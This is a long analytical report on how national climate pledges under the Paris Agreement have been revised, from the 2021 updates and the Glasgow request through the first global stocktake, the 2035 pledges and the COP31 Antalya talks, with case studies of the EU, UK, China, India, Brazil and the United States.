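In *UNEP: Current climate commitments are 'weak promises, not yet delivered'*, a Carbon Brief article, Zeke Hausfather (2021) points out that UNEP had cut its projection of 2030 emissions under current policies by 4 billion tonnes. This first substantial revision since 2017 reflected new policies, cheaper clean energy and the pandemic. UNEP's projection for the unconditional NDCs also fell by 4 billion tonnes. In aggregate, the pledges became stricter by about as much as expected emissions fell, so the additional effort they required hardly changed.

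The new targets were still meaningful. UNEP projected that the G20 as a group would miss them without further policies, and argued that a new target achievable with existing policies would show a lack of ambition. Canada and the United States raised their targets while still off course to meet the old ones.

Many developing countries made all or part of their targets conditional on finance or technology from abroad. The World Resources Institute found that the number of wholly conditional NDCs fell from 50 to 34 with the update, but conditions still made a large difference to projected emissions. The UNFCCC secretariat estimated that world emissions in 2030 would be 3.6 per cent below the 2019 level if parties carried out everything in their NDCs, but 3.1 per cent above it if they carried out only the unconditional parts.

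### The Glasgow request

At Glasgow in November 2021, governments asked parties to "revisit and strengthen" their 2030 targets by the end of 2022 rather than wait for the next five-yearly round. Parties were to do so "as necessary" to align with the Paris temperature goal, taking account of national circumstances (World Resources Institute's *5 Ways the Glasgow Climate Pact Aims to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions*). Taryn Fransen, a policy expert at the institute, told Scientific American that the purpose was to start closing some of the gap for 2030. But the qualifying words left each government free to decide that its target needed no change.

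When the secretariat took stock on 23 September 2022, only 24 of the 193 parties had submitted a new or updated NDC since Glasgow. Climate Home News' *Gap to 1.5C yawns, as most governments miss UN deadline* counted 23 and reported that most of them had added policy detail without strengthening their headline targets.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2022* (2022) estimated that the NDCs submitted since Glasgow would reduce 2030 emissions by about 0.5 billion tonnes, mainly through pledges by Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea. This was less than 1 per cent of projected emissions, and about a tenth of the 4.8 billion tonnes that UNEP attributed to all updates since the first Paris pledges. The UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre, which co-produces the report, called the period "a wasted year" in its announcement, also titled *Emissions Gap Report 2022* (2022).

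Even the half-billion tonnes probably overstates the effect of the request. The number of parties with a new or updated NDC rose from 152 to 166 after Glasgow, according to UNEP, which suggests that more than half of the 24 were late for the earlier deadline rather than revising a second time. South Korea had also announced a stricter target before the conference, according to UNEP's 2021 report.

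The British government's COP26 Presidency, which had led the Glasgow talks and had an interest in their success, put the reduction since Glasgow at 1.4 billion tonnes. Both figures are small compared with UNEP's estimate of the 2030 emissions gap, which was 15 billion tonnes for 2°C and 23 billion for 1.5°C if parties carried out their unconditional NDCs.

However, year-to-year changes in the gap are a poor measure of tightening. UNEP's estimate of the gap for 1.5°C fell by about 5 billion tonnes from the year before, almost entirely because of new methods and scenarios. Its estimate for 2°C rose by about 2 billion tonnes, mainly because of a correction to historical emissions.

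A few large emitters could have made the Glasgow round much more significant. Climate Action Tracker calculated in *Despite Glasgow Climate Pact 2030 climate target updates have stalled* that the EU, the United States and China could close about a fifth of the 1.5°C gap by raising their targets by 5 to 10 percentage points. UNEP did not name any of the three as a main contributor.

The UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* counted NDCs from another 20 parties in the year after the September cut-off. According to SDG News' *Global Climate Targets Lag*, by July 2024 Climate Action Tracker had found stricter targets in only 5 of the 69 updates since 2022, though it had not analysed 27 of them.

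### What came before each round

Governments had known about the first round's deadline since 2015 but had only about a year's notice of the second. Political conditions also differed. In the two years before Glasgow, several major emitters announced dates for reaching net zero, when removals of greenhouse gases balance the remaining emissions. UNEP's 2021 report counted 50 parties with such pledges, covering more than half of world emissions.

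Some of the largest reductions in the 2020–21 update followed net-zero commitments or a change of government. The European Union (2020) presented its stricter 2030 target alongside the goal of climate neutrality by 2050. The United States submitted its new target after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president in January 2021. China and Japan both announced net-zero dates in 2020, before announcing stricter 2030 targets.

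Fewer large emitters had this kind of domestic momentum in 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had worsened an energy and cost-of-living crisis, and the World Resources Institute's *Where Do We Stand on COP26 Climate Promises?* (2022) also mentions the pandemic and US-China tension over Taiwan. Australia was the main exception. Islands Business singled it out among major emitters for significantly increasing its ambition, a few months after voters had changed the government.

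This pattern suggests that deadlines do little unless governments already have a reason to act. Kyoto's second period supports this reading, since the request to "revisit" targets by 2014 produced no stricter ones. On this view, review rounds mainly record decisions that governments have made at home.

But a deadline can also influence those decisions. A government may announce a net-zero goal because a summit is approaching, or a minister may use the date to force a choice that the cabinet would otherwise put off. In the UNFCCC's September 2021 announcement of the *Full NDC Synthesis Report*, Patricia Espinosa, then head of its secretariat, said that the Paris mechanism for raising ambition "is working". That year's stricter targets are consistent with her claim but do not prove it, because nobody knows what the same governments would have pledged without the deadline.

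The weak response in 2022 is equally hard to interpret. Many governments had updated their targets only a year or two earlier and may have had little more to offer, whatever they thought of the request. The shorter notice and the energy crisis may also have mattered, and two rounds are too few to separate these effects.

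## The first global stocktake and the 2035 pledges

The NDCs that governments submitted from 2024 onwards, generally with targets for 2035, were the first to follow a global stocktake. In the rounds before and after Glasgow, governments responded to a deadline or a request. This time they also had an agreed statement of how much the world would have to cut. If the full Paris cycle works better than a deadline alone, the difference should be visible in these pledges.

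### How the first stocktake ran

The first stocktake lasted from late 2021 to December 2023. The secretariat began by gathering material, including governments' reports, submissions from outside organisations and the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The first transparency reports under the Paris rules were not due until the end of 2024, so the evidence on what each government was doing came from older and patchier reporting.

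During the technical phase, which overlapped with this work, negotiators and outside experts held three rounds of discussion between June 2022 and June 2023. The two officials who chaired the discussions published a synthesis in September 2023. In the political phase, ministers and negotiators at the Dubai climate conference turned the findings into a decision, which they adopted on 13 December 2023.

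The decision recognised that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require world emissions to fall from 2019 levels by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. It called on parties to contribute to global efforts such as tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency and "transitioning away" from fossil fuels in energy systems.

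Governments had about a year to revise their existing NDCs and another year to submit new ones for 2035 (Tibrewal, Tanaka and colleagues, *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges*, 2023). The Dubai decision's wording on the new NDCs was mild. It "encouraged" parties to raise their ambition and reaffirmed that each determines its own contribution (UNFCCC, *2025 NDC Synthesis Report*, 2025).

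Tibrewal and colleagues also estimated that if every country made the upper end of its 2030 target a tenth stricter, so that a 30 per cent cut became 33 per cent, world emissions in 2030 would be about 5 billion tonnes lower. Getting close to the 60 per cent benchmark would require combining stricter 2030 targets with earlier net-zero dates, net-zero targets for the countries that had none, deeper cuts in methane and nitrous oxide, and an end to deforestation. Together, these measures would bring emissions in 2035 to 55 per cent below the 2019 level.

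The Dubai decision does not name any country that should do more. The Rulebook bans singling out parties, and because parties decide by consensus, any government could have blocked a text that criticised it. Governments have also never agreed how to divide a global cut such as the 60 per cent among themselves.

### Late pledges

New NDCs were due in February 2025 because parties must submit them nine to twelve months before the relevant conference, in this case the one in Belém. According to the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*, this interval is meant to make the pledges clear and understandable before governments meet, partly through a synthesis report by the secretariat. The compliance committee had 171 cases before it in early April, which implies that only about two dozen parties had submitted by then.

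The table shows how the count grew and how the secretariat's estimate of the combined effect changed with it.

| Cut-off date | New NDCs | Parties covered | Share of world emissions | Projected emissions in 2035, against 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 64 | About 30% | −10%, including an allowance for missing pledges |
| 9 November 2025 | 86 | 113 | About 69% | About −12% |
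| 31 August 2026 | 127 | 154 | 71% | −6%, or −9% with conditional targets |

Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) gives the number of parties and the share of emissions for November 2025. The number of parties rose by 49 in under six weeks, but 28 of these were the EU and its members, which share one NDC. The 49 parties submitted only 22 new NDCs between them, but these raised the share of emissions from about 30 to 69 per cent. Large emitters were therefore prominent among the parties that waited until the last weeks before the conference.

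Late submission defeated the purpose of the early deadline. If a government publishes its target in February, its neighbours can press it to improve the offer before November, and in principle it could do so. A cabinet that announces a figure a few weeks before a summit is unlikely to reopen the question there. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), a record of the Belém talks, also found that most NDCs came significantly later than expected and that some countries had still not submitted one.

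Parties continued to submit overdue NDCs during 2026. The COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the Antalya conference, put the number of parties with new NDCs at 163 on 9 November 2026. A later draft from the Presidency raised this to 167 on 18 November. Most parties therefore submitted an NDC, as the Paris Agreement requires, but many were more than a year late.

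### What the pledges add up to

The secretariat published its main assessment of the round on 27 October 2026. It covered 127 new NDCs from 154 parties, according to the UNFCCC. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that world emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below the 2019 level if governments carry out their unconditional targets, and 9 per cent below if they also meet their conditional ones. The stocktake's benchmark was a 60 per cent cut.

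The estimate had been more favourable a year earlier, when far fewer pledges had been submitted. The October 2025 synthesis covered only about 30 per cent of world emissions, so the secretariat also considered targets that governments had announced but not yet submitted, according to the website of the Belém conference, COP30 (2025). With those included, the estimated cut was 10 per cent. A November update, summarised by IISD, put it at about 12 per cent.

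Hürriyet Daily News gives two reasons for the lower figure in 2026. The secretariat could replace much of its modelling with actual pledges, and it removed the United States, which had left the Paris Agreement. If the late pledges were weaker than the secretariat had assumed, the ratchet delivered less than observers expected. If the US exit accounts for most of the change, the other parties may have pledged about as much as the secretariat had assumed. The totals alone do not show how much each reason contributed. The US exit also makes the coverage figures hard to compare, since the share of emissions covered rose by only two percentage points while the number of parties rose by 41.

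UNEP had published its estimate six days before the secretariat. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the executive summary, in which UNEP finds that fully implementing the new NDCs would cut world emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 to 2035. The cut needed was 45 per cent. At a constant rate, that would require emissions to fall by nearly 6 per cent a year, while the pledges imply a fall of 1 to 2 per cent a year.

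The pledges deliver a tenth of the necessary cut according to the newspaper's account of the secretariat's report, but "at most a third" according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, which covers UNEP's report. Most of the difference comes from how the secretariat and UNEP set up the comparison.

| | UNFCCC secretariat | UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2019 | 2025 |
| Projected cut by 2035 | 6%, or 9% with conditional targets | 11–15% |
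| Cut needed by 2035 | About 60% | 45% |
| What the benchmark assumes | Warming stays at or near 1.5°C | Warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Projected cut, roughly converted to a 2019 base | 6–9% | 7–11% |
| Cut needed, roughly converted to a 2019 base | About 60% | About 42% |

The conversion in the last two rows assumes that world emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year, the average since 2016 according to Carbon Brief's summary of the UNEP report. At that rate, emissions in 2025 were about 5 per cent higher than in 2019, so a cut to the same 2035 level looks larger when measured from 2025. On a common base, the two estimates of the pledges nearly agree. Differences in the countries covered and in the treatment of the United States could explain the remaining difference.

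The benchmarks differ much more, because UNEP changed its benchmark in 2026. Its previous report used a scenario in which emissions began to fall steeply in 2020. They did not, and UNEP concluded that the world had lost the chance to stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It replaced that scenario with one that has the "lowest possible" overshoot, in which steep cuts begin in 2025. The world then exceeds 1.5°C for decades and has a roughly even chance of getting back below it by 2100.

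Desdemona Despair also reproduces figures showing how this change affects the emissions gap. Even if governments meet their conditional targets, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the new scenario, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one. The estimated gap therefore shrank by 9 billion tonnes without any government raising a target. The gap for keeping warming below 2°C is 6 billion tonnes.

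UNEP had good reason to replace a scenario that had become impossible, but the change shows that the ratchet's five-year cycle was too slow for the problem it was supposed to track. Governments agreed the 60 per cent benchmark in December 2023 to guide their 2035 targets. UNEP dropped the pathway behind it less than three years later, when some parties had still not submitted those targets.

Taken together, the 2035 pledges do not make emissions fall noticeably faster than the 2030 pledges. UNEP puts emissions 5 to 8 per cent below the 2025 level in 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent below it in 2035. The further cut between 2030 and 2035 is therefore 6 or 7 percentage points, about as much as the cut between 2025 and 2030. A 2035 target that only continues the existing line is still lower than the 2030 target, so a government can present it as a progression.

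Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, also concludes that the 2035 round has closed without meaningfully improving the outlook, with projected warming under governments' 2030 and 2035 targets unchanged from the year before.

### Whether governments used the stocktake

The stocktake could have influenced the NDCs in ways the total does not show. For example, the Dubai decision might have led a government to extend its target to more gases and sectors or to add a renewable energy goal. The secretariat's 2026 synthesis found "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes, according to the draft decision that the COP31 Presidency circulated in Antalya. The UNFCCC also reports significant progress in making climate part of ordinary policymaking, but describes the cuts in projected emissions as "substantially off track".

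These findings are compatible, since a government can refer to every part of the Dubai decision and still choose a weak target. The finding on uptake also needs some caution because the Paris rules ask each party to explain how the stocktake informed its NDC, which gives nearly every government a reason to mention it. It is hard to tell from a synthesis of what governments wrote whether the stocktake prompted a policy or a ministry had already planned it and then described it in the stocktake's terms.

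Renewable energy is the clearest case. In a summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, UNEP reports global progress in several areas the stocktake covered and says solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. This trend began years before the Dubai decision, so a high renewables target in an NDC is weak evidence that the decision changed anything.

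A better test would compare what governments planned just before December 2023 with what they pledged afterwards. The total allows only a crude comparison, in which the effect looks small. The stocktake may still have prevented weaker pledges, or provided material for domestic debates that will affect later policy.

Governments that wanted no further rules also used the positive finding. Zimbabwe, speaking for the African Group in Antalya, cited the synthesis report as evidence of progress in NDCs while arguing that parties needed no new guidance on what an NDC should contain (Chatterjee 2026, *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, Third World Network).

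### The Antalya conference

Governments first tried to respond to the weak pledges in Belém in November 2025, where they launched new efforts to "strengthen" climate targets (Carbon Brief, *COP30*, 2025). At the preparatory talks in Bonn the following June, negotiators failed to agree on scaling up emissions cuts (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, *Bonn climate talks*, 2026).

Turkey and Australia, which jointly presided over the Antalya conference (COP31) in November 2026, proposed a cover decision, an overarching political text. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) records requests for NDCs aligned with 1.5°C and objections to any top-down targets.

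The draft of 16 November would have asked parties to "revisit and strengthen" their NDCs, "as necessary", before the second stocktake, much the same words governments had used in Glasgow. The draft added that developing countries could do this only with adequate support from developed ones. By 19 November, the presidency had removed the request from the corresponding section, where the COP31 Presidency now only urged parties to "strive to overachieve" their existing targets.

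The final text, known as the Antalya pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for deep and rapid emissions cuts, but did not explicitly recognise the need to transition away from fossil fuels (Das, *COP31 ends with no major deal*, 2026). The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without a cover decision.

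Observers disagree about who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. They write for Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. But they also report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact without that language and opposed including a voluntary roadmap for the transition. All parties had accepted the phrase "transitioning away" in Dubai three years earlier, but they could not agree on a text that built on it.

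### No agreement on what an NDC should contain

Two narrower negotiations in Antalya bore more directly on the ratchet. One was about the "features" that every NDC should have, a question governments had postponed in 2024. The EU, the UK, Norway, Canada and other developed countries now wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable, and so did the small island states and the least developed countries. Such a rule would have addressed a weakness of the 2021 update, when UNEP could not compare a third of the new NDCs with the previous ones.

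China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, replied that comparing NDCs would be "intrusive" and that each party decides what its NDC contains. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, also saw no need for additional guidance. China rejected a reference to the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion, which it thought went far beyond the Paris Agreement.

Egypt's objections, which Chatterjee reports in more detail, are harder to dismiss as a defence of weak targets. Egypt said that nobody had defined an NDC aligned with 1.5°C, and that defining one would first require agreement on each country's fair share, based on its historical responsibility. It also argued that a party could meet the most complicated formal requirements and "still have no ambition". Both points are correct. Comparable NDCs would not by themselves make any target stricter, although they would make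 it easier to notice when a government had weakened one.

Egypt added that the Paris Agreement does not provide for judging the ambition of NDCs. It pointed to the global stocktake instead, although the stocktake is allowed to consider only collective progress.

The other negotiation concerned the mitigation work programme, a series of dialogues on how to cut emissions faster. The programme was up for review and renewal, and parties disagreed over its link to the stocktake. The contested paragraph was cautiously worded, providing for parties to exchange views while taking the stocktake's outcome into account "as appropriate" and respecting the nationally determined character of NDCs.

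Russia and the Arab Group refused this, according to Chatterjee (2026), *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*. Russia said the programme must not become an additional mechanism for reaching stocktake outcomes. The EU, Switzerland, the small island states and a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries all wanted the programme linked to the stocktake. China's group proposed deleting the paragraph to save the rest of the decision, but Russia said it objected to the whole decision.

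Peru, speaking for the Latin American and Caribbean group, conceded that the programme's dialogues had not raised ambition. The lack of a decision to continue them may therefore make little difference to emissions. The reasons no decision was reached matter more, since several governments would not accept even a forum for discussing the stocktake's findings. Under the conference's draft rules of procedure, both this item and the one on NDC features go automatically onto the agenda of the next session.

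### The second stocktake

Governments did launch the second global stocktake, at a ministerial event on 18 November, and it will end at the 2028 climate conference. Roychowdhury (2026), in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*, reports that it will draw on the parties' biennial transparency reports, which did not exist during the first stocktake. By 18 November parties had submitted 140 first-round reports and expert reviewers had completed 112 reviews, according to the later draft from the COP31 Presidency. The second stocktake should therefore have much better evidence on whether governments are carrying out their pledges.

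The IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report may not be ready in time for the stocktake to use it. Developed countries and the least developed countries want it finished without delay, while major developing economies oppose a timetable they consider rushed. Parties also repeated older disagreements at the launch. Developed countries called for a faster move away from fossil fuels to limit how long warming exceeds 1.5°C, and developing countries asked for grants and technology.

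On 3 December, the UNFCCC's executive secretary, Simon Stiell, proposed that successive conferences build on one another in the two years before the stocktake concludes (Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*). The next regular NDCs are not due until 2030, and Antalya produced no new request to strengthen existing ones, so the 2035 targets will improve before then only if governments choose to reopen them.

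## What six large emitters did with their targets

The weak global totals combine very different national records. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China, India, Brazil and the United States have all tightened their headline targets since 2015, but only some of the new targets require more than existing policies would achieve.

| Party | 2015 target | Updates, 2020–23 | 2035 target |
|---|---|---|---|
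| EU | At least 40% below 1990 by 2030 | At least 55% below 1990 by 2030 | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 |
| UK | Part of the EU target | 68% below 1990 by 2030 | 81% below 1990 |
| China | CO₂ peaks around 2030; CO₂ per unit of GDP 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 | CO₂ peaks before 2030; CO₂ per unit of GDP over 65% below 2005 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak |
| India | Emissions per unit of GDP 33–35% below 2005 by 2030 | 45% below 2005 by 2030 | 47% below 2005 |
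| Brazil | 37% below 2005 by 2025; 43% by 2030 | By 2030: 43% (2020), 50% (2022), 53% (2023) | 59–67% below 2005 |
| US | 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 50–52% below 2005 by 2030 | 61–66% below 2005 (void since January 2026) |

*Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (Dafnomilis, Hooijschuur and colleagues, 2025) converts these targets into tonnes so they can be compared, and projects each country's emissions under the policies it had adopted by July 2025. India submitted its 2035 target later, on 24 April 2026, so the figures for its targets and projected emissions come from Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026). Those figures exclude forests and land use, which the other figures in the table include.

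| Party | Emissions in 2019 | 2030 target | 2035 target | 2035 under existing policies | Is the 2035 target below existing policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.4–2.0 | Mostly; the ranges overlap |
| UK | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.29–0.39 | Yes |
| China | 12.5 | 13.2–13.8 | 12.5–13.0 | 10.3–12.2 | No |
| India | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 4.9–5.5 | No |
| Brazil | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9–1.1 | 1.7–1.8 | Yes |
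| US | 5.8 | 3.2–3.3 | 2.3–2.6 | 4.8–5.0 | Yes, while it applied |

*Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.*

A target below a country's projected emissions requires more of its government, but the country is also on course to miss it. The UK and Brazil are off track for 2035 partly because they promised a lot. Rogelj (2026), a lead author of UNEP's Emissions Gap Report, points out that countries on track typically have targets much weaker than current trends. Of the 14 emitters whose 2035 targets Dafnomilis and colleagues assessed, only China, Russia and Turkey were clearly on track. Turkey's target allows 640 million tonnes, while its existing policies would lead to 465–580 million.

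### Domestic law in the EU and the UK

The EU raised its 2030 target from 40 to 55 per cent in December 2020. Part of the increase came from an accounting change, because the new target also counts the carbon that forests and soils absorb. The European Climate Law of 2021 limits this contribution to 225 million tonnes, so emissions themselves still have to fall by about 53 per cent, much more than under the old target.

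The Climate Law made the 55 per cent cut and climate neutrality by 2050 legally binding. The EU then passed the Fit for 55 package of laws to meet the 2030 target. Dafnomilis and colleagues find that EU-level measures bring projected emissions within 2 per cent of that target if governments carry them out in full. Member states' own policies fall short of the target because some governments have yet to turn EU rules into national law. The European Commission can take governments that fail to meet this obligation to the EU's Court of Justice. No one has comparable powers over an NDC under the Paris Agreement.

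The EU's 2035 target is a range of emissions cuts from 66.25 to 72.5 per cent. The lower figure lies on a straight line from 55 per cent in 2030 to 100 per cent in 2050, so it requires only steady progress towards the neutrality goal already in EU law. The upper figure lies on a line from 55 per cent in 2030 to 90 per cent in 2040. The Commission had proposed the 90 per cent target in July 2025, but governments had not yet agreed on it when they announced the range that September. Negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament settled on 90 per cent in December 2025, and allowed up to 5 percentage points of it to come from international carbon credits.

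*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), a brief from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, compared 14 of the G20's 2035 targets with straight lines to the countries' own net-zero goals. This is a modest standard, but only eight of the targets met it.

In December 2020, the UK announced its first separate NDC, which promised to cut emissions by 68 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Domestic law required less. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, about 12 years in advance, and the budget for 2028–2032 then required a cut of only 57 per cent. The UK was about to host the Glasgow conference and wanted other governments to raise their targets, so the Paris process may have led it to set a stricter target than domestic law had.

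The order was reversed for 2035. In 2021 Parliament approved a carbon budget for 2033–2037 equivalent to a cut of 78 per cent by 2035, including the UK's share of international aviation and shipping. The NDC of 81 per cent excludes those two sectors but otherwise requires about the same effort, so the government pledged a target it already had a legal duty to meet.

The Climate Change Act also gives campaigners grounds to take the government to court. The High Court ruled in 2022, and again in 2024, that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them. Policies still fall short of the targets. Even on the more generous projection, which counts policies with uncertain funding or timelines, British emissions in 2035 would be 285 million tonnes against a target of 155 million. A new government could also remove the target. In October 2025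 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

### Brazil's change of baseline

A percentage target depends on the quantity to which the percentage applies:

*Emissions allowed = base-year emissions × (1 − percentage cut)*

A government that raises its estimate of base-year emissions therefore loosens its target, unless it also raises the percentage. Brazil loosened its target this way in December 2020. It had promised in 2015 to cut emissions by 43 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030. Its new NDC kept the 43 per cent but used a newer emissions inventory, in which the 2005 figure was about a third higher. The table shows Brazil's 2030 target, in billion tonnes, in each of four submissions.

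| NDC | Estimate of 2005 emissions | Cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53.1% | 1.2 |

Brazil's 2020 update allowed about 400 million tonnes more emissions in 2030 than its original target, although the headline percentage cut had not changed. To keep the original limit of 1.2 billion tonnes, Brazil would have had to promise a cut of 57 per cent.

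The headline percentage in Brazil's 2022 update was even more misleading. It had risen from 43 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent, yet the target allowed slightly more emissions than the original. In 2023, after a change of government, Brazil raised the percentage to 53, which only brought the limit in tonnes back to its 2015 level.

Brazil backslid by keeping its percentage target unchanged when its estimate of 2005 emissions rose. Revising the inventory was not in itself backsliding, since estimates of past emissions from deforestation are uncertain. Brazil's 2023 NDC removed the ambiguity by stating its targets in tonnes, so a later revision of the 2005 figure would not alter them.

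Mexico loosened its target in the same way in December 2020, on a smaller scale. It had promised to cut emissions to 22 per cent below a forecast for 2030 that assumed no new policies. It kept the percentage and raised the forecast from 973 to 991 million tonnes, so the limit rose from 759 to 773 million. In 2021 UNEP found that Brazil and Mexico were the two G20 members whose new targets were looser than their old ones. In 2022 Mexico raised its cut to 35 per cent.

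A target set against a forecast is especially easy to adjust, because nobody can observe the emissions that would have occurred without new policies. But a revised forecast can also make a target stricter. Ethiopia's unconditional target fell from 360 million tonnes in 2030 to 145 million in 2035, and Dafnomilis and colleagues attribute part of the change to a revised forecast.

Countries can also adjust how they count land-use emissions. In a draft of its new NDC, Indonesia cut its estimate of 2019 land-use emissions from 925 to 221 million tonnes without explaining why. Japan leaves forests out of its base year but counts the carbon they absorb in the target year, which makes its target easier to reach.

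Brazil's 2035 target is stricter than its 2030 target in both tonnes and percentages, and it would require emissions far below the level expected under existing policies. Brazil intends to achieve the lower end of the cut, 59 per cent, at home. The upper end, 67 per cent, depends on international support and could involve carbon credits.

Whether Brazil meets the target will depend heavily on deforestation, which can change much faster than a power system. Amazon deforestation rose sharply in the first half of 2025, which Dafnomilis and colleagues link mainly to criminal activity such as arson and illegal clearing. By October 2026, deforestation in some regions had fallen to the lowest level on record, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026). The table's projection, made in 2025, may therefore be too pessimistic.

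### China and India

China has tightened its targets on paper in every round. It moved its target date for peak carbon dioxide emissions from "around" 2030 to "before" 2030, and raised its 2030 target for the share of energy from non-fossil sources from about 20 to about 25 per cent. Its 2035 target is its first for absolute emissions across the economy, and it covers all greenhouse gases. In the same NDC, China aims to raise the non-fossil share above 30 per cent and to reach 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

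Dafnomilis and colleagues project that existing policies will meet all the 2035 targets, which therefore "do not drive any additional emission reductions". Even their least favourable projection for China puts its emissions about 350 million tonnes below the level required by the strictest reading of its target.

China's 2035 target also has an unusual baseline: a cut of 7–10 per cent from peak emissions, which the government has not stated in tonnes. Dafnomilis and colleagues' conversion of the target into tonnes implies a peak of about 13.9 billion tonnes. If emissions peaked 100 million tonnes higher, the target would allow 90–93 million tonnes more in 2035. A government that wanted an easier target would have some reason to let emissions rise before the peak, though nothing suggests that China has done so deliberately.

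India's main target limits emissions per unit of GDP, so the permitted total depends on economic growth. The step from a 45 per cent cut by 2030 to a 47 per cent cut by 2035 lowers permitted emissions per unit of GDP by less than 4 per cent. But the totals that Climate Action Tracker derives from the targets imply that the economy grows by about 36 per cent over those five years:

*4.8 billion tonnes × (0.53 ÷ 0.55) × 1.36 ≈ 6.3 billion tonnes*

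Permitted emissions therefore rise by 1.5 billion tonnes, even though the target looks slightly stricter. The calculation is sensitive to the growth forecast, and India's NDC does not include one.

India's existing policies would cut emissions per unit of GDP by 47–49 per cent by 2030 and 54–60 per cent by 2035. Without further action, India could therefore meet both its 47 per cent emissions target for 2035 and its power target five years early. According to Mongabay India's *India's updated climate plan targets 47% emissions cut and 60% clean power* (2026), the government targeted 40 per cent non-fossil power capacity by 2030 in its first NDC, raised the target to 50 per cent in 2022, and now aims for 60 per cent by 2035. India reached 50 per cent in July 2025, and Climate Action Tracker expects 63–64 per cent by 2030. India nevertheless describes the 60 per cent target as conditional on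 international finance.

Defenders of both governments see these as cautious promises from countries that prefer to exceed their targets. China had planned to reach 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and had 1,673 gigawatts by June 2025. When President Xi Jinping announced the 2035 targets, he said China would strive to do better. A cautious target also makes sense for a government that cannot predict how fast its economy and electricity demand will grow.

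India also has an argument from fairness. It emitted 2.1 tonnes per person in 2019, compared with 7.5 in the EU and 17.1 in the United States. Down To Earth's *India unveils new UN climate target* reports that the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, called the new targets a commitment to climate multilateralism. India's government approved the targets two months after the United States left the Paris Agreement, when it could have cited the American exit as a reason to offer nothing new.

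Critics reply that a target above the existing emissions trend does not constrain emissions. Climate Action Tracker accepts that India's NDC is credible as a continuation of national policy, but concludes that it will not cut emissions beyond what that policy already delivers. It also objects to the choice of measures. Half of India's power capacity is now non-fossil, but those sources generate a much smaller share of its electricity, and a capacity target does not require any coal plant to run less.

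The two readings are compatible, since one explains why a government picked a low number and the other describes the number's effect. But caution about an uncertain future explains India's newest target less well than its earlier ones. By April 2026 the government knew it had met its 2030 capacity target five years early, and it still chose a 2035 figure that analysts expect the country to pass by 2030.

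China has not consistently exceeded its targets either. It has beaten those for building wind and solar capacity but is, according to Dafnomilis and colleagues, "very much off track" on carbon dioxide per unit of GDP (carbon intensity) for both 2025 and 2030. Energy demand has grown faster than clean power could displace fossil fuels. The carbon intensity target is therefore the 2030 target most likely to require a change of policy.

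Such targets may still have some value as a floor. If a later Indian government cut support for renewables, or if Chinese emissions failed to fall after their peak, other countries could point to the commitment in the NDC. The floor is low, though. India's emissions in 2035 could exceed the current projection by 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes without breaching the target.

When Climate Action Tracker estimates the warming that would follow from countries' 2030 and 2035 targets, it replaces any target weaker than existing policies with the emissions level those policies would deliver. Otherwise, countries that promised less than they were already doing would make the outlook seem worse than it is.

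### The United States leaves twice

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 under President Obama. President Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but the agreement's three-year waiting period delayed formal notice until November 2019, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020. President Biden brought the country back in on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The waiting period had already passed, so the exit took effect just over a year later, on 27 January 2026.

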